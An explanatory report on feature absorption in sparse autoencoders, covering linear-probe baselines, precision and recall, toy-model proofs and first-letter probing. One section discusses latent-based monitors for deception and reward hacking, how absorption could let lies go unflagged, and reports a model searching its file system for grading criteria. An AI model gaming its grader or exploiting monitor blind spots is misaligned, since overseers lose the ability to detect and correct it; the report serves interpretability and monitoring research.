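# How to measure feature absorption: linear-probe baselines, precision and recall, and absorption rates

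## What feature absorption is and why it has to be measured

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders, the networks that interpretability researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into units a person can name. It occurs when a unit that appears to detect a general concept, such as words beginning with S, fails to activate on some of those words, and a more specific unit, such as one for the word "short", represents the general concept instead. Anyone who uses the general unit as a detector gets a wrong answer on those words, with no sign of the error. Measuring absorption means counting these failures and showing that another unit accounts for them.

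### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at each token position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Its value at a chosen layer is called an activation, and the rest of this report builds on activations.

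Much of interpretability research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. An activation a is then a sum,

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the direction for one concept and each x measures how strongly that concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, stress two properties of this picture: directions for different concepts add together, and scaling a direction up means more of the same concept. A model seems to need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all stand at right angles, and some overlap. This crowding is known as superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain, researchers proposed it as the reason why single neurons so often respond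 to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the crowding. It takes in an activation a and computes two things:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. Each entry of f corresponds to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, which fires when its entry is above zero. The function σ, typically a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or a variant of it, leaves most entries at exactly zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction â is the sum of the decoder directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by that latent's entry in f, plus a constant offset. The SAE is trained to bring â close to a while keeping few latents active, without being given a list of concepts to find.

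The most important detail of this design for absorption is that the weights that determine when a latent fires are separate from the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A latent can therefore add the "starts with S" direction without firing on every word that starts with S.

An SAE's width is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined one SAE with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so on average fewer than one in 250 of its latents fire on a token.

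Much of the literature uses "feature" both for something in the model and for a unit of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues distinguish the two, and absorption is hard to describe otherwise because it is a mismatch between them. A concept is a property that a person can label in the input, such as "this word starts with S". A feature is the direction in the model's activations that represents the concept. A latent is a unit of the SAE, which may or may not match any feature. When researchers report a "deception feature" from an SAE, they are reporting a latent that a person or another model labeled after reading some of the text on which it fires.

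### The general latent and its exceptions

The word "short" starts with S, so whenever the feature for "short" is present in an activation, the feature for "starts with S" should be present too, but the reverse does not hold. Two such features form a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. An SAE with one latent for each can reconstruct the activation in two ways.

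| Solution | Latent | Fires on | Writes into the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | General | Every word starting with S | "starts with S" |
| Separate | Specific | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbing | General | Words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbing | Specific | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

On the token "short", both solutions produce the same total, so their reconstructions are equally good. The absorbing solution uses one active latent instead of the two that the separate solution needs, so training for sparsity favours the absorbing solution.

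Absorption occurs when the main latents for a concept (the one or few that serve as the SAE's detectors for it) are inactive or weak on some of the concept's examples, while a more specific latent, called the absorbing latent, supplies the concept's direction there. The error is in the SAE's account of the model, and the model itself has lost nothing. In the case that Chanin and colleagues traced in detail, the model could still spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on its activations still found the initial S.

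Absorption resembles feature splitting, a milder phenomenon that was identified earlier, in which one latent in a narrow SAE becomes several in a wider one. For example, a latent for words starting with L may split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. A person can state what each new latent covers, and together they still cover the concept. With absorption, a latent fails to fire on some tokens that fit its label, and the label doesn't suggest which ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, describes a hypothetical "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the tokens it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. It also gives the example of pigs and mammals, where the SAE may end up with one latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs.

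Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in September 2024 and reported finding it in every language-model SAE they tested. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected their paper, *A is for Absorption*, for an oral presentation in 2025.

### Why a latent's strongest activations do not reveal it

People usually work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, which public sites such as Neuronpedia collect on a page for each latent. For the absorbing solution in the table above, the general latent's page would list words such as "snake", "sun" and "silver", all of them correct. "Short" would be missing, but so would thousands of S-words that the latent does fire on, so a reader would have no reason to notice its absence. A longer list would not help, because it would still include only tokens where the latent fired. The absorbing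 latent's page would show "short" in various spellings, with no sign of a link to first letters.

Before the term "feature absorption" existed, Anthropic's interpretability team found that an SAE latent can fail to fire on much of the text about its concept. In July 2024 the team re-examined some latents it had presented a few months earlier as examples of what an SAE can find, including latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. It had already checked that the concept was usually present when the latent fired. To check whether the latent fired when the concept was present, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept, and kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. The latents did not fire at all on most of these snippets. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage on what stops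 nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, which had scored 10.

That result shows that the latent didn't fire, which could have more than one cause. The team found that other latents with related but narrower roles fired on the missed passages, such as one active near the word "brain". Absorption would explain this, but it would be explained equally well if the SAE had split a broad topic among several related latents, and the team leaned toward that second explanation.

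Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often a latent with a convincing label misses much of the text that fits the label. They used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the generated text was off-topic, human raters compared passages without knowing which were generated. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

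About 6% of the latents that looked cleanest had serious gaps. This figure does not apply to SAEs in general, because the method had to discard nearly four fifths of the sampled latents, mostly ones that are rare or need a long context, and the remaining latents probably over-represent simple cases. It is also not an absorption rate, because Tian and colleagues treat absorption as only one form of poor sensitivity, the form with a known cause.

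A latent's top examples can mislead even about what it does respond to. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. Sorting text along almost any direction seems to bring similar sentences together, and people are good at naming what they share.

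### When the latent is meant to be an alarm

A "starts with S" latent that misses a few words does no harm, but developers have begun to use latents to look for misconduct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a monitoring pipeline built on latents for deception, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (gaming the score of a task) and other concepts. The pipeline sampled transcripts from the model's training, took each latent's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged transcripts where this reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. It surfaced real incidents, including one in which a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria.

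A rule of this kind depends on the latent firing. Suppose a narrower latent, such as one for false statements about money, had absorbed the deception direction. The general deception latent would then not fire on financial lies, and no reviewer would see those transcripts unless another latent on the list fired. The pipeline's record of successes would look the same with or without this absorption.

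Nobody has shown that this happened, and the known cases in which latents gave no warning do not settle the matter. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a party game that rewards lying. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. The results are preliminary, and the labels may be wrong. Anthropic's system card describes a similar case, in which another interpretability tool indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it, but no latent for that concept turned up. Anthropic guessed that the SAE might be too small to have learned one, which would be a different fault from absorption.

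The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A classifier trained directly on the activations did almost perfectly, even on types of prompt absent from its training data. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples, and fitting them took around 20 latents together. The team lists absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but does not attribute this result to it. They note that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the classifier combines many concepts.

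These cases would all look the same from outside, and telling them apart requires a concept whose presence no one disputes. Spelling is a good choice because a line of code can check whether a word starts with S, which is why most work on measuring absorption uses first letters. Deception would be a poor choice because people disagree about what counts and no one can label it token by token.

### Precision, recall and the order of the measurement

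With labels in hand, a latent becomes a classifier that one can mark like any other. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts a latent as saying "yes" whenever its activation is above zero, and the same convention works for real models. Let TP (true positives) be the number of tokens where the latent fires and the concept is present, FP (false positives) the number where it fires and the concept is absent, and FN (false negatives) the number where the concept is present and the latent is silent. Then

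precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's examples on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Anthropic's notes call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity", but "specificity" means something else in medical statistics, so "precision" and "recall" are safer. Reading a latent's top activations gives a rough impression of its precision when it fires strongly, but no information about its recall.

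Absorption lowers recall and can leave precision unchanged, so F1 alone is a poor measure of it. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S. A latent that fires on only 950 of them, and on no other tokens, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.974. A latent that fires on all 1,000 and on 53 other tokens has the same F1 to three decimal places, even though it has no misses that absorption could explain.

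Low recall does not prove absorption, because the model may not represent the concept on the missed tokens, in which case the latent should not fire. Researchers check for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier (usually a logistic regression) trained on labelled activations. The probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and classifies an activation a as positive when w·a + b is above zero. The vector w, called the probe direction, serves as an estimate of the feature. If the probe detects the S in an activation on which the latent does not fire, the activation contains that information. This does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear classifier can read many properties of the input even from randomly initialised networks.

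To measure absorption, a researcher first trains a linear probe for the concept and confirms that it works on tokens it was not trained on. The researcher then identifies the main latents, the one or few SAE latents that best match the concept, and compares their precision and recall with the probe's on the same tokens. Finally, for each token that the probe gets right and the main latents miss, the researcher checks which other latents fire and tests whether one of them supplies the missing direction.

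## Why sparsity training makes general latents fall silent

The last of those steps assumes that some other latent supplies the missing direction. We expect one to do so because absorption lowers the SAE's training loss. The training objective shows how large this reduction is and what it depends on.

### The saving from firing one latent instead of two

The standard objective has two terms:

loss = E‖a − â‖² + λ E(f₁ + f₂ + …)

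E is the average over tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up how strongly the latents fire, and the constant λ sets its weight.

Chanin and colleagues apply this objective to the smallest possible hierarchy, which has one parent feature ("starts with S") and one child ("short"). Their directions are orthogonal unit vectors, d₁ for the parent and d₂ for the child. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is d₁, d₁ + d₂ or zero. Let p₁₀ be the probability that the parent occurs alone and p₁₁ the probability that both occur. In the proof, they compare SAEs that have no bias terms and differ only in a number δ between 0 and 1.

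| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | d₁ − δd₂ | d₁ |
| Child | d₂ | d₂ + δd₁ |

At δ = 0 each latent stands for one feature. At δ = 1 the child latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction.

When the input is d₁, the parent latent fires at 1, the child latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is d₁. When the input is d₁ + d₂, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

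â = (1 − δ)d₁ + (d₂ + δd₁) = d₁ + d₂.

The δ cancels, so the reconstruction is perfect for every member of the family. The average activation does depend on δ:

E(f₁ + f₂) = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This cost falls steadily as δ grows. If the parent occurs on a quarter of inputs and the child on a twentieth, then p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the cost drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The reconstruction error is zero for every δ, so within this family training pushes δ towards 1.

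The algebra also shows how a latent that detects the "starts with S" direction can stay inactive on a word whose activation contains that direction. The activation for "short" contains both d₁ and d₂, and the parent's encoder row subtracts δ for the d₂ part, which exactly cancels the d₁ contribution when δ = 1. Absorbing a child reduces the sparsity loss by p₁₁, so the reduction is larger for common words than for rare ones.

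### Beyond one family of solutions

Shi and colleagues point out that comparing SAEs within one family cannot show that the best SAE overall absorbs features. They also list the other simplifications: features are orthogonal and all have strength 1, there are no offsets, and decoder columns can have any length.

The column lengths matter most, because they give absorption an unfair advantage. At δ = 1 the child's column, d₂ + d₁, has length √2, so the child latent writes more into the reconstruction without paying for more activation. Many SAEs rule this out by holding every column at length 1. The child latent must then fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector, and the cost becomes

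p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀.

With the same probabilities, the loss under full absorption is now about 0.271. Absorption reduces the loss by 0.029 instead of 0.050, but the loss still falls at every step from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

In this two-feature case, full absorption has the lowest average total activation of any SAE with unit-length decoder columns that reconstructs perfectly, including those outside the family. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the activations on an input must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. The input d₁ has length 1 and probability 0.20, and d₁ + d₂ has length √2 and probability 0.05. The average total activation is therefore at least 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or 0.271, and full absorption reaches this minimum. Two latents are enough because a hierarchy produces only two non-zero inputs, and each can have its own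 latent. Two independent features produce three non-zero inputs (either one alone, or both), so giving each input its own latent would require a third.

Some newer designs, such as JumpReLU SAEs, penalise the number of active latents (the L0) instead of their total strength. Full absorption also minimises this penalty, since every non-zero input needs at least one active latent and full absorption uses exactly one. Unlike the total strength, though, the count does not fall until δ reaches 1 and the parent latent switches off. For the same kind of penalty, *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) derives a penalty strength above which coding a whole family of concepts by its shared parent direction gives a lower loss than coding the children.

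Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general result for an idealised SAE with unit-length columns and an encoder that can produce any activations. At a minimum of the loss, no latent can fire only when another latent is firing, unless their columns are identical. The family above shows why. A small step towards absorption lowers the parent latent's activation by δ and raises the child latent's by only about δ²/2, so the first step always lowers the loss. Absorption removes this instability by making the two latents mutually exclusive, so that one fires on "short" and the other on S-words other than "short".

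Dorrell checked a related condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Text unlike the training data, such as French articles or computer code, did produce violations, and these tended to be in hierarchical pairs. The lack of violations on familiar text is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because a pair will usually pass if the narrower latent fires even once without the broader one, and because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum.

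Absorption might also persist for a reason unrelated to sparsity. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss with no sparsity penalty and prove that if some encoder makes one latent fire on all the children of a concept, another encoder can split one child off into its own latent. They link such patterns to partial minima, where training can get stuck because changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement. This claim is weaker than the sparsity argument because it shows that absorption is possible and that training might not escape it, but not that training favours it.

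### A model with four known features

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data built from features they had defined. They placed four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space, each firing at strength 1. The first fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million such inputs.

When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each and matching encoder and decoder directions. The researchers then made the second feature fire only when the first did, keeping everything else the same, including its overall rate of 5% of inputs. This gives the probabilities used in the proof. The parent latent stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder column became a mixture of the parent and child directions.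 The latents for the other two features remained correct.

The four directions do not overlap, so superposition cannot be the cause. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post on these experiments, describes the same pattern in a version with superposition, where there are ten features in nine dimensions.

### Where partial absorption comes from

Real features vary in strength, and when one concept implies another, there are usually exceptions. Allowing for both produces partial absorption, in which the parent latent still fires but more weakly than it should. The table shows sample activations from the paper and the blog post.

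| Setting | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, fixed strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
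| The same, with a higher L1 penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| The same, with a higher L1 penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

These numbers fit the proof closely. With unit-length columns, when the parent latent is at 1 − δ, the child latent should be at √(1 + δ²). A parent latent at 0 implies 1.41 for the child, one at 0.22 implies 1.27, and one at 0.67 implies 1.05. Training seems to have reached a solution from the proof's family in each setting, with a different δ each time.

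In the second setting, the strength of the parent feature varies around 1 while the child's stays fixed. The absorbing latent has a single decoder column, so it always adds the two directions in the same proportion and cannot follow the parent's ups and downs. In this SAE it adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever the child is present, and the parent latent makes up the difference: 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 the child latent has already added slightly too much. The parent latent cannot fire at a negative value to take the excess away, so it is silent. This asymmetry explains why the absorbed share sits near the bottom of the parent's usual range, where a correction is almost always possible. (The paper gives the spread as a variance of 0.1 and the blog post as a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is probably right, since with the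 larger spread the SAE would overshoot often.)

When the parent latent fires weakly, a metric that counts any activation above zero as a detection would score the 0.22 and 0.12 rows as correct, even though another latent carries most of the parent's direction. The same concept at the same layer would then produce hits and misses depending on small differences in strength.

In the third setting, the child occurs with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. Absorption now makes the reconstruction less accurate, because a child latent that always adds some of the parent's direction adds it wrongly when the parent is absent. With a penalty of 0.005, absorption was partial, and the parent latent fell only to 0.67. Raising the penalty to 0.02 caused full absorption. The child latent then fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone. If its column mixes the two directions equally, as the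 1.40 in the row above suggests, the reconstruction contained half of the child and an equal amount of the absent parent.

The fourth experiment replaced the L1 penalty with a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps an average of k latents active per input across a batch and discards the rest. Chanin and colleagues used twelve features at right angles to one another. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the others on 15%. They set k to 2 (a figure caption gives 12, which would hardly constrain an SAE on twelve features) and again found clear absorption. A likely reason is that an average of 2.14 features are present, slightly more than k. If one latent covers parent and child together, the SAE needs only 1.90 active latents on average. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction here, so a cap on active latents still favors it even without the penalty.

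### Larger simulations and real SAEs

Training does not always reach the solution that the theory favours when the problem is harder than one with four features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all. The exact optimum for two nested features is known to merge parent and child into one column, but none of the 200 SAEs contained such a column, and none recovered the full set of features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly from directions that mostly matched no single feature well. Another 3,300 runs with ordinary minibatch training also produced no merges.

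This is good evidence that we cannot predict what a trained SAE will do from the minimum of its loss. It is less informative about SAEs for language models. Between 23% and 48% of Plascencia's latents fired on a typical input, far more than in an SAE for a language model, so these networks were barely sparse. A nested child also appeared on only about one input in a thousand, so p₁₁ was very small, and therefore so was the reward for absorbing.

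Real SAEs do absorb, but not quite as the proof describes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines first-letter latents and finds that the absorbing latent's concept usually overlaps with the letter concept rather than being a child of it. On tokens where both apply, the SAE uses the more specific one. For instance, a latent for the meaning of "short" might also fire on translations that begin with letters other than S. This is closer to the 95% experiment than to the strict hierarchy, which suggests that the strength of the sparsity penalty matters in practice.

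The same paper shows that absorption is spread across many latents. In one SAE with about 65,000 latents, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Sparsity can cause a general latent to fall silent through absorption, but most of the misses in that study had other causes. Only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed had another latent firing in its place. Some of the rest were words whose first letter the model encodes weakly, including many Indonesian verbs that the probe still classified correctly.

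### The pattern a metric has to find

In both the proof and the experiments, absorption makes the encoder and decoder point in different directions in both the parent latent and the child latent. The parent latent's encoder gains a negative component along the child's direction, so the latent fails to fire when the child feature is present, but its decoder column is unchanged. The child latent's decoder gains a positive component along the parent's direction, while its encoder, at least in a strict hierarchy, still detects only the child feature.

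If the encoder and decoder weights had to be equal, a hole in the parent's encoder would also appear in its decoder and spoil the reconstruction of every other S-word. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights removed absorption in the artificial data, with and without superposition. But *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it. It also reports that tying failed on artificial data when the SAE had fewer latents than features, the condition that produces feature hedging (the mixing of correlated features in one latent). Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents, are another attempted remedy.

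Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could be used to detect absorption, but warn that it can have other causes. In the four-feature model, full absorption lowers the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder from 1 to 0.71. The mismatch can be much smaller in a language model. Suppose the child's direction is five times as strong in the activation as the parent's. The parent's encoder then needs to subtract only a fifth as much to cancel its response, so its cosine with the decoder stays at 0.98. The child's decoder column has a cosine of only 0.20 with the parent's direction, but the child latent fires about five times as strongly, so it still adds the parent's full contribution. The real "short" latent fits this description. Its decoder had about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, and it fired about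 five times as strongly.

A change from 1 to 0.98 would be invisible in practice, because encoders and decoders differ anyway. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured their similarity in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. It averaged about 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored much lower. A more reliable test is to multiply each latent's activation on a given token by the component of its decoder column along the parent's direction. On an absorbed token, this product is small or zero for the parent latent and large for another latent.

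## Training the linear probe that serves as the baseline

Calculating that product requires the parent feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues chose this direction themselves in the four-feature model, but in a language model it is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the same linear probe they use to identify where a latent should fire.

### The first-letter dataset

Few datasets have labels as good as the first-letter labels that Chanin and colleagues used, which are exact for every token in the vocabulary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, an established set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. If an ungrammatical sentence is mislabelled as grammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text that correctly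 fires on it is counted as a false positive.

Earlier work also suggested that a linear classifier could find the letters. The blog post *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j* trained 26 linear probes on the token embeddings (the vectors with which a model begins its computation) of the language model GPT-J. The probes' F1 scores were close to those other researchers had achieved with small neural networks.

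The standard procedure has four steps.

1. Take every token in the vocabulary that consists only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Label each with its first letter.
2. Put each token into the template "{token} has the first letter:", after a few completed examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T".
3. Run the model and record the residual stream at the token itself, at the layer where the SAE operates.
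4. Assign 80% of the tokens to training and 20% to testing, and fit one logistic regression per letter on the training tokens.

If the prompt ends with "dog has the first letter:", the model predicts the letter at the colon, but step 3 records the activation at "dog". This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so at "dog" it has processed the completed examples but not the words that follow. The position matters because the activation at the colon would mix the spelling of "dog" with the model's preparation to output "D".

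The prompt can also be used to check whether the model can name the first letter correctly. Given ten examples, Gemma 2 2B named first letters with high accuracy for tokens of any length, although it was worse at spelling out longer tokens in full.

All scores, including those of the SAE latents, come from the 20% of tokens that the probe did not train on. The vocabulary contains several forms of many words, such as "short", "Short" and "short" with a leading space, and a random split may put some forms in the training set and others in the test set. A probe could then classify a test token correctly by recognising the word, without having found a general direction for S. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would prevent this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar precaution for text classification, where the researchers removed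 duplicate texts, including test texts that also appeared in the training data.

### Fitting the classifier

For one letter, let y be 1 if a token starts with it and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression turns an activation a into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

and training adjusts w and b to minimise

−average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖².

The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label. The second part penalises large weights. The probe's cut-off, w·a + b = 0, corresponds to p = 0.5.

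The penalty is meant to limit overfitting. A linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any labels on up to d + 1 points in general position. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a probe trained on 2,000 tokens could reach a perfect training score on random labels. The full vocabulary is much larger, but overfitting is still a risk for concepts with few examples.

Researchers usually set α by cross-validation within the training data. In the five-fold version, they divide the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tries six penalty settings this way and repeats the selection of latents inside every fold. Selecting the latents beforehand would let the held-out part influence a choice it is supposed to test.

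Class imbalance makes the resulting scores hard to interpret. With 26 letters, an average letter covers about 4% of tokens, so a classifier that always predicts "no" is about 96% accurate. F1 avoids this problem but depends on how common the letter is. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the tokens that start with its letter and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If the letter covers 10% of tokens, F1 is 0.93. If it covers 1%, F1 is 0.65, because false positives slightly outnumber correct detections, even though the probe separates the two classes equally well in both cases. An F1 of 0.65 for a latent therefore means little without the probe's F1 for the same letter.

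### Comparing a latent with the probe on equal terms

The probe and the latent should take the same activations as input, from the same layer and token position, and be tested on the same tokens. If the probe uses layer 10 and the SAE uses layer 5, a difference in their scores may only show that the model represents first letters more clearly in later layers.

Researchers also have to choose the latent using only the training tokens. If they pick the one with the best test score from an SAE with 16,000 latents, part of that score is luck. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents by how much their mean activation differed between positive and negative training examples, and looked at the test data only afterwards.

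Even then the probe has an advantage, because its thousands of weights were fitted to the labels. The SAE's training used no labels and did not require zero to be a useful cut-off for a latent. One can narrow this gap by fitting a single threshold t to the latent on the training tokens and counting a detection only when the latent's activation exceeds t.

Suppose a latent fires on 900 of 1,000 S-words and on 200 other tokens, giving an F1 of 0.86. If many of the false positives are weak, a higher threshold might remove 150 of them and lose only 20 correct detections, raising F1 to 0.91. The 100 S-words on which the latent did not fire remain misses, since no threshold above zero can recover an activation of zero. Fitting a threshold therefore removes much of the disadvantage in precision while leaving full absorption visible in recall. Both scores are worth reporting, because the score at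 zero shows what a person gets by reading the latent directly, and the score at t shows how well the latent can do with a fitted threshold.

Many comparisons avoid thresholds by using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is a poor choice for measuring absorption because it understates how many examples a latent misses. If a latent never fires on negatives and has recall r, its AUC is (1 + r)/2, because each missed example ties with every negative at zero. Such a latent gets an AUC of 0.95 even if it misses a tenth of the positive examples.

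### Where the probe misjudges what a latent should detect

Researchers treat the probe's score as a ceiling for the latent, and *SAEBench* scores absorption only on tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe is too weak, this rule discards tokens where absorption may have occurred, and the absorption count is too low.

A probe can also score misleadingly well by using something that merely accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human text from ChatGPT's. One SAE latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text more often ended with a space. The ordinary logistic regression had learned the same shortcut. When the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Similarly,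 a first-letter probe for M could get the Indonesian verbs mentioned earlier right by recognising the language, since many of them begin with "me-". A latent that responded only to the letter might not fire on these words, and this would wrongly be counted as a miss.

Shortcuts of this kind can go undetected in tests on held-out data, because the test set usually contains the same shortcuts. Unfamiliar combinations of features are a harder test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) withholds particular combinations from training, using artificial data, and reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on them.

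A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. *SAEBench* tested probes on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, using text-classification tasks that cover subjects such as professions and product reviews. The probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model's activations and 84% on those of the same network with random, untrained weights. The untrained network had learned nothing about professions, but its activations still carried information about which words were in the text, and the probes learned to classify the text from that.

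This problem affects first letters less than it affects such topics. In an untrained network, the vectors for "short" and "sun" have nothing in common, so a probe trained on one learns nothing about the other. If a probe does well on held-out words, that is evidence that training gave the vectors for words with the same first letter something in common. It still doesn't show that the model uses the information at that point. At around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. Chanin and colleagues could still find first-letter latents at the word's position in later layers, but changing them had little effect on the answer.

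For earlier layers, there is direct evidence that the model uses the direction the probe finds. When Chanin and colleagues removed this direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

### How far the weight vector can be from the feature

The probe must also estimate the feature's direction, and it can do this badly even when it classifies almost perfectly. Training fits w to separate two groups of activations, and the direction that separates them best may differ from the direction the model uses to write the concept.

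Suppose the feature of interest has the unit direction d₁, and an unrelated feature has a unit direction d₂ that overlaps with it, with d₁·d₂ = c. A probe with w = d₁ would respond to the unrelated feature as well. To ignore it, w must be at right angles to d₂, which gives

w = d₁ − c d₂.

The cosine similarity between this w and d₁ is √(1 − c²). An overlap of c = 0.3 gives 0.95, which is harmless, but c = 0.6 gives 0.80. In superposition, a feature overlaps slightly with many others, so the small deviations can add up.

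Correlated concepts have the opposite effect on the probe. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are at right angles, but the two features always occur together in the training data, so the labels don't distinguish them. A probe with a penalty on its weights will weight both equally, and w will point along d₁ + d₂. Its cosine with each feature is 0.71. A latent that represents only the second feature then appears to carry a large part of the first, and a researcher could mistake it for an absorbing latent. This error is most dangerous when a concept's examples are few or similar, such as when nearly all the training words for a letter come from one word family.

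A simple check is to train two probes on separate halves of the training tokens and compare their directions. If they differ a lot, the estimated direction is unstable, even when both probes have high F1. Agreement is weaker evidence that the direction is right, since both probes can rely on the same shortcut.

### Control tasks and weak probes

A control task measures how well a probe does when the labels are unrelated to the tokens' real properties. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. For first letters, one shuffles the labels across tokens, keeping the number of tokens per letter the same, and then repeats the procedure with the same penalty and split.

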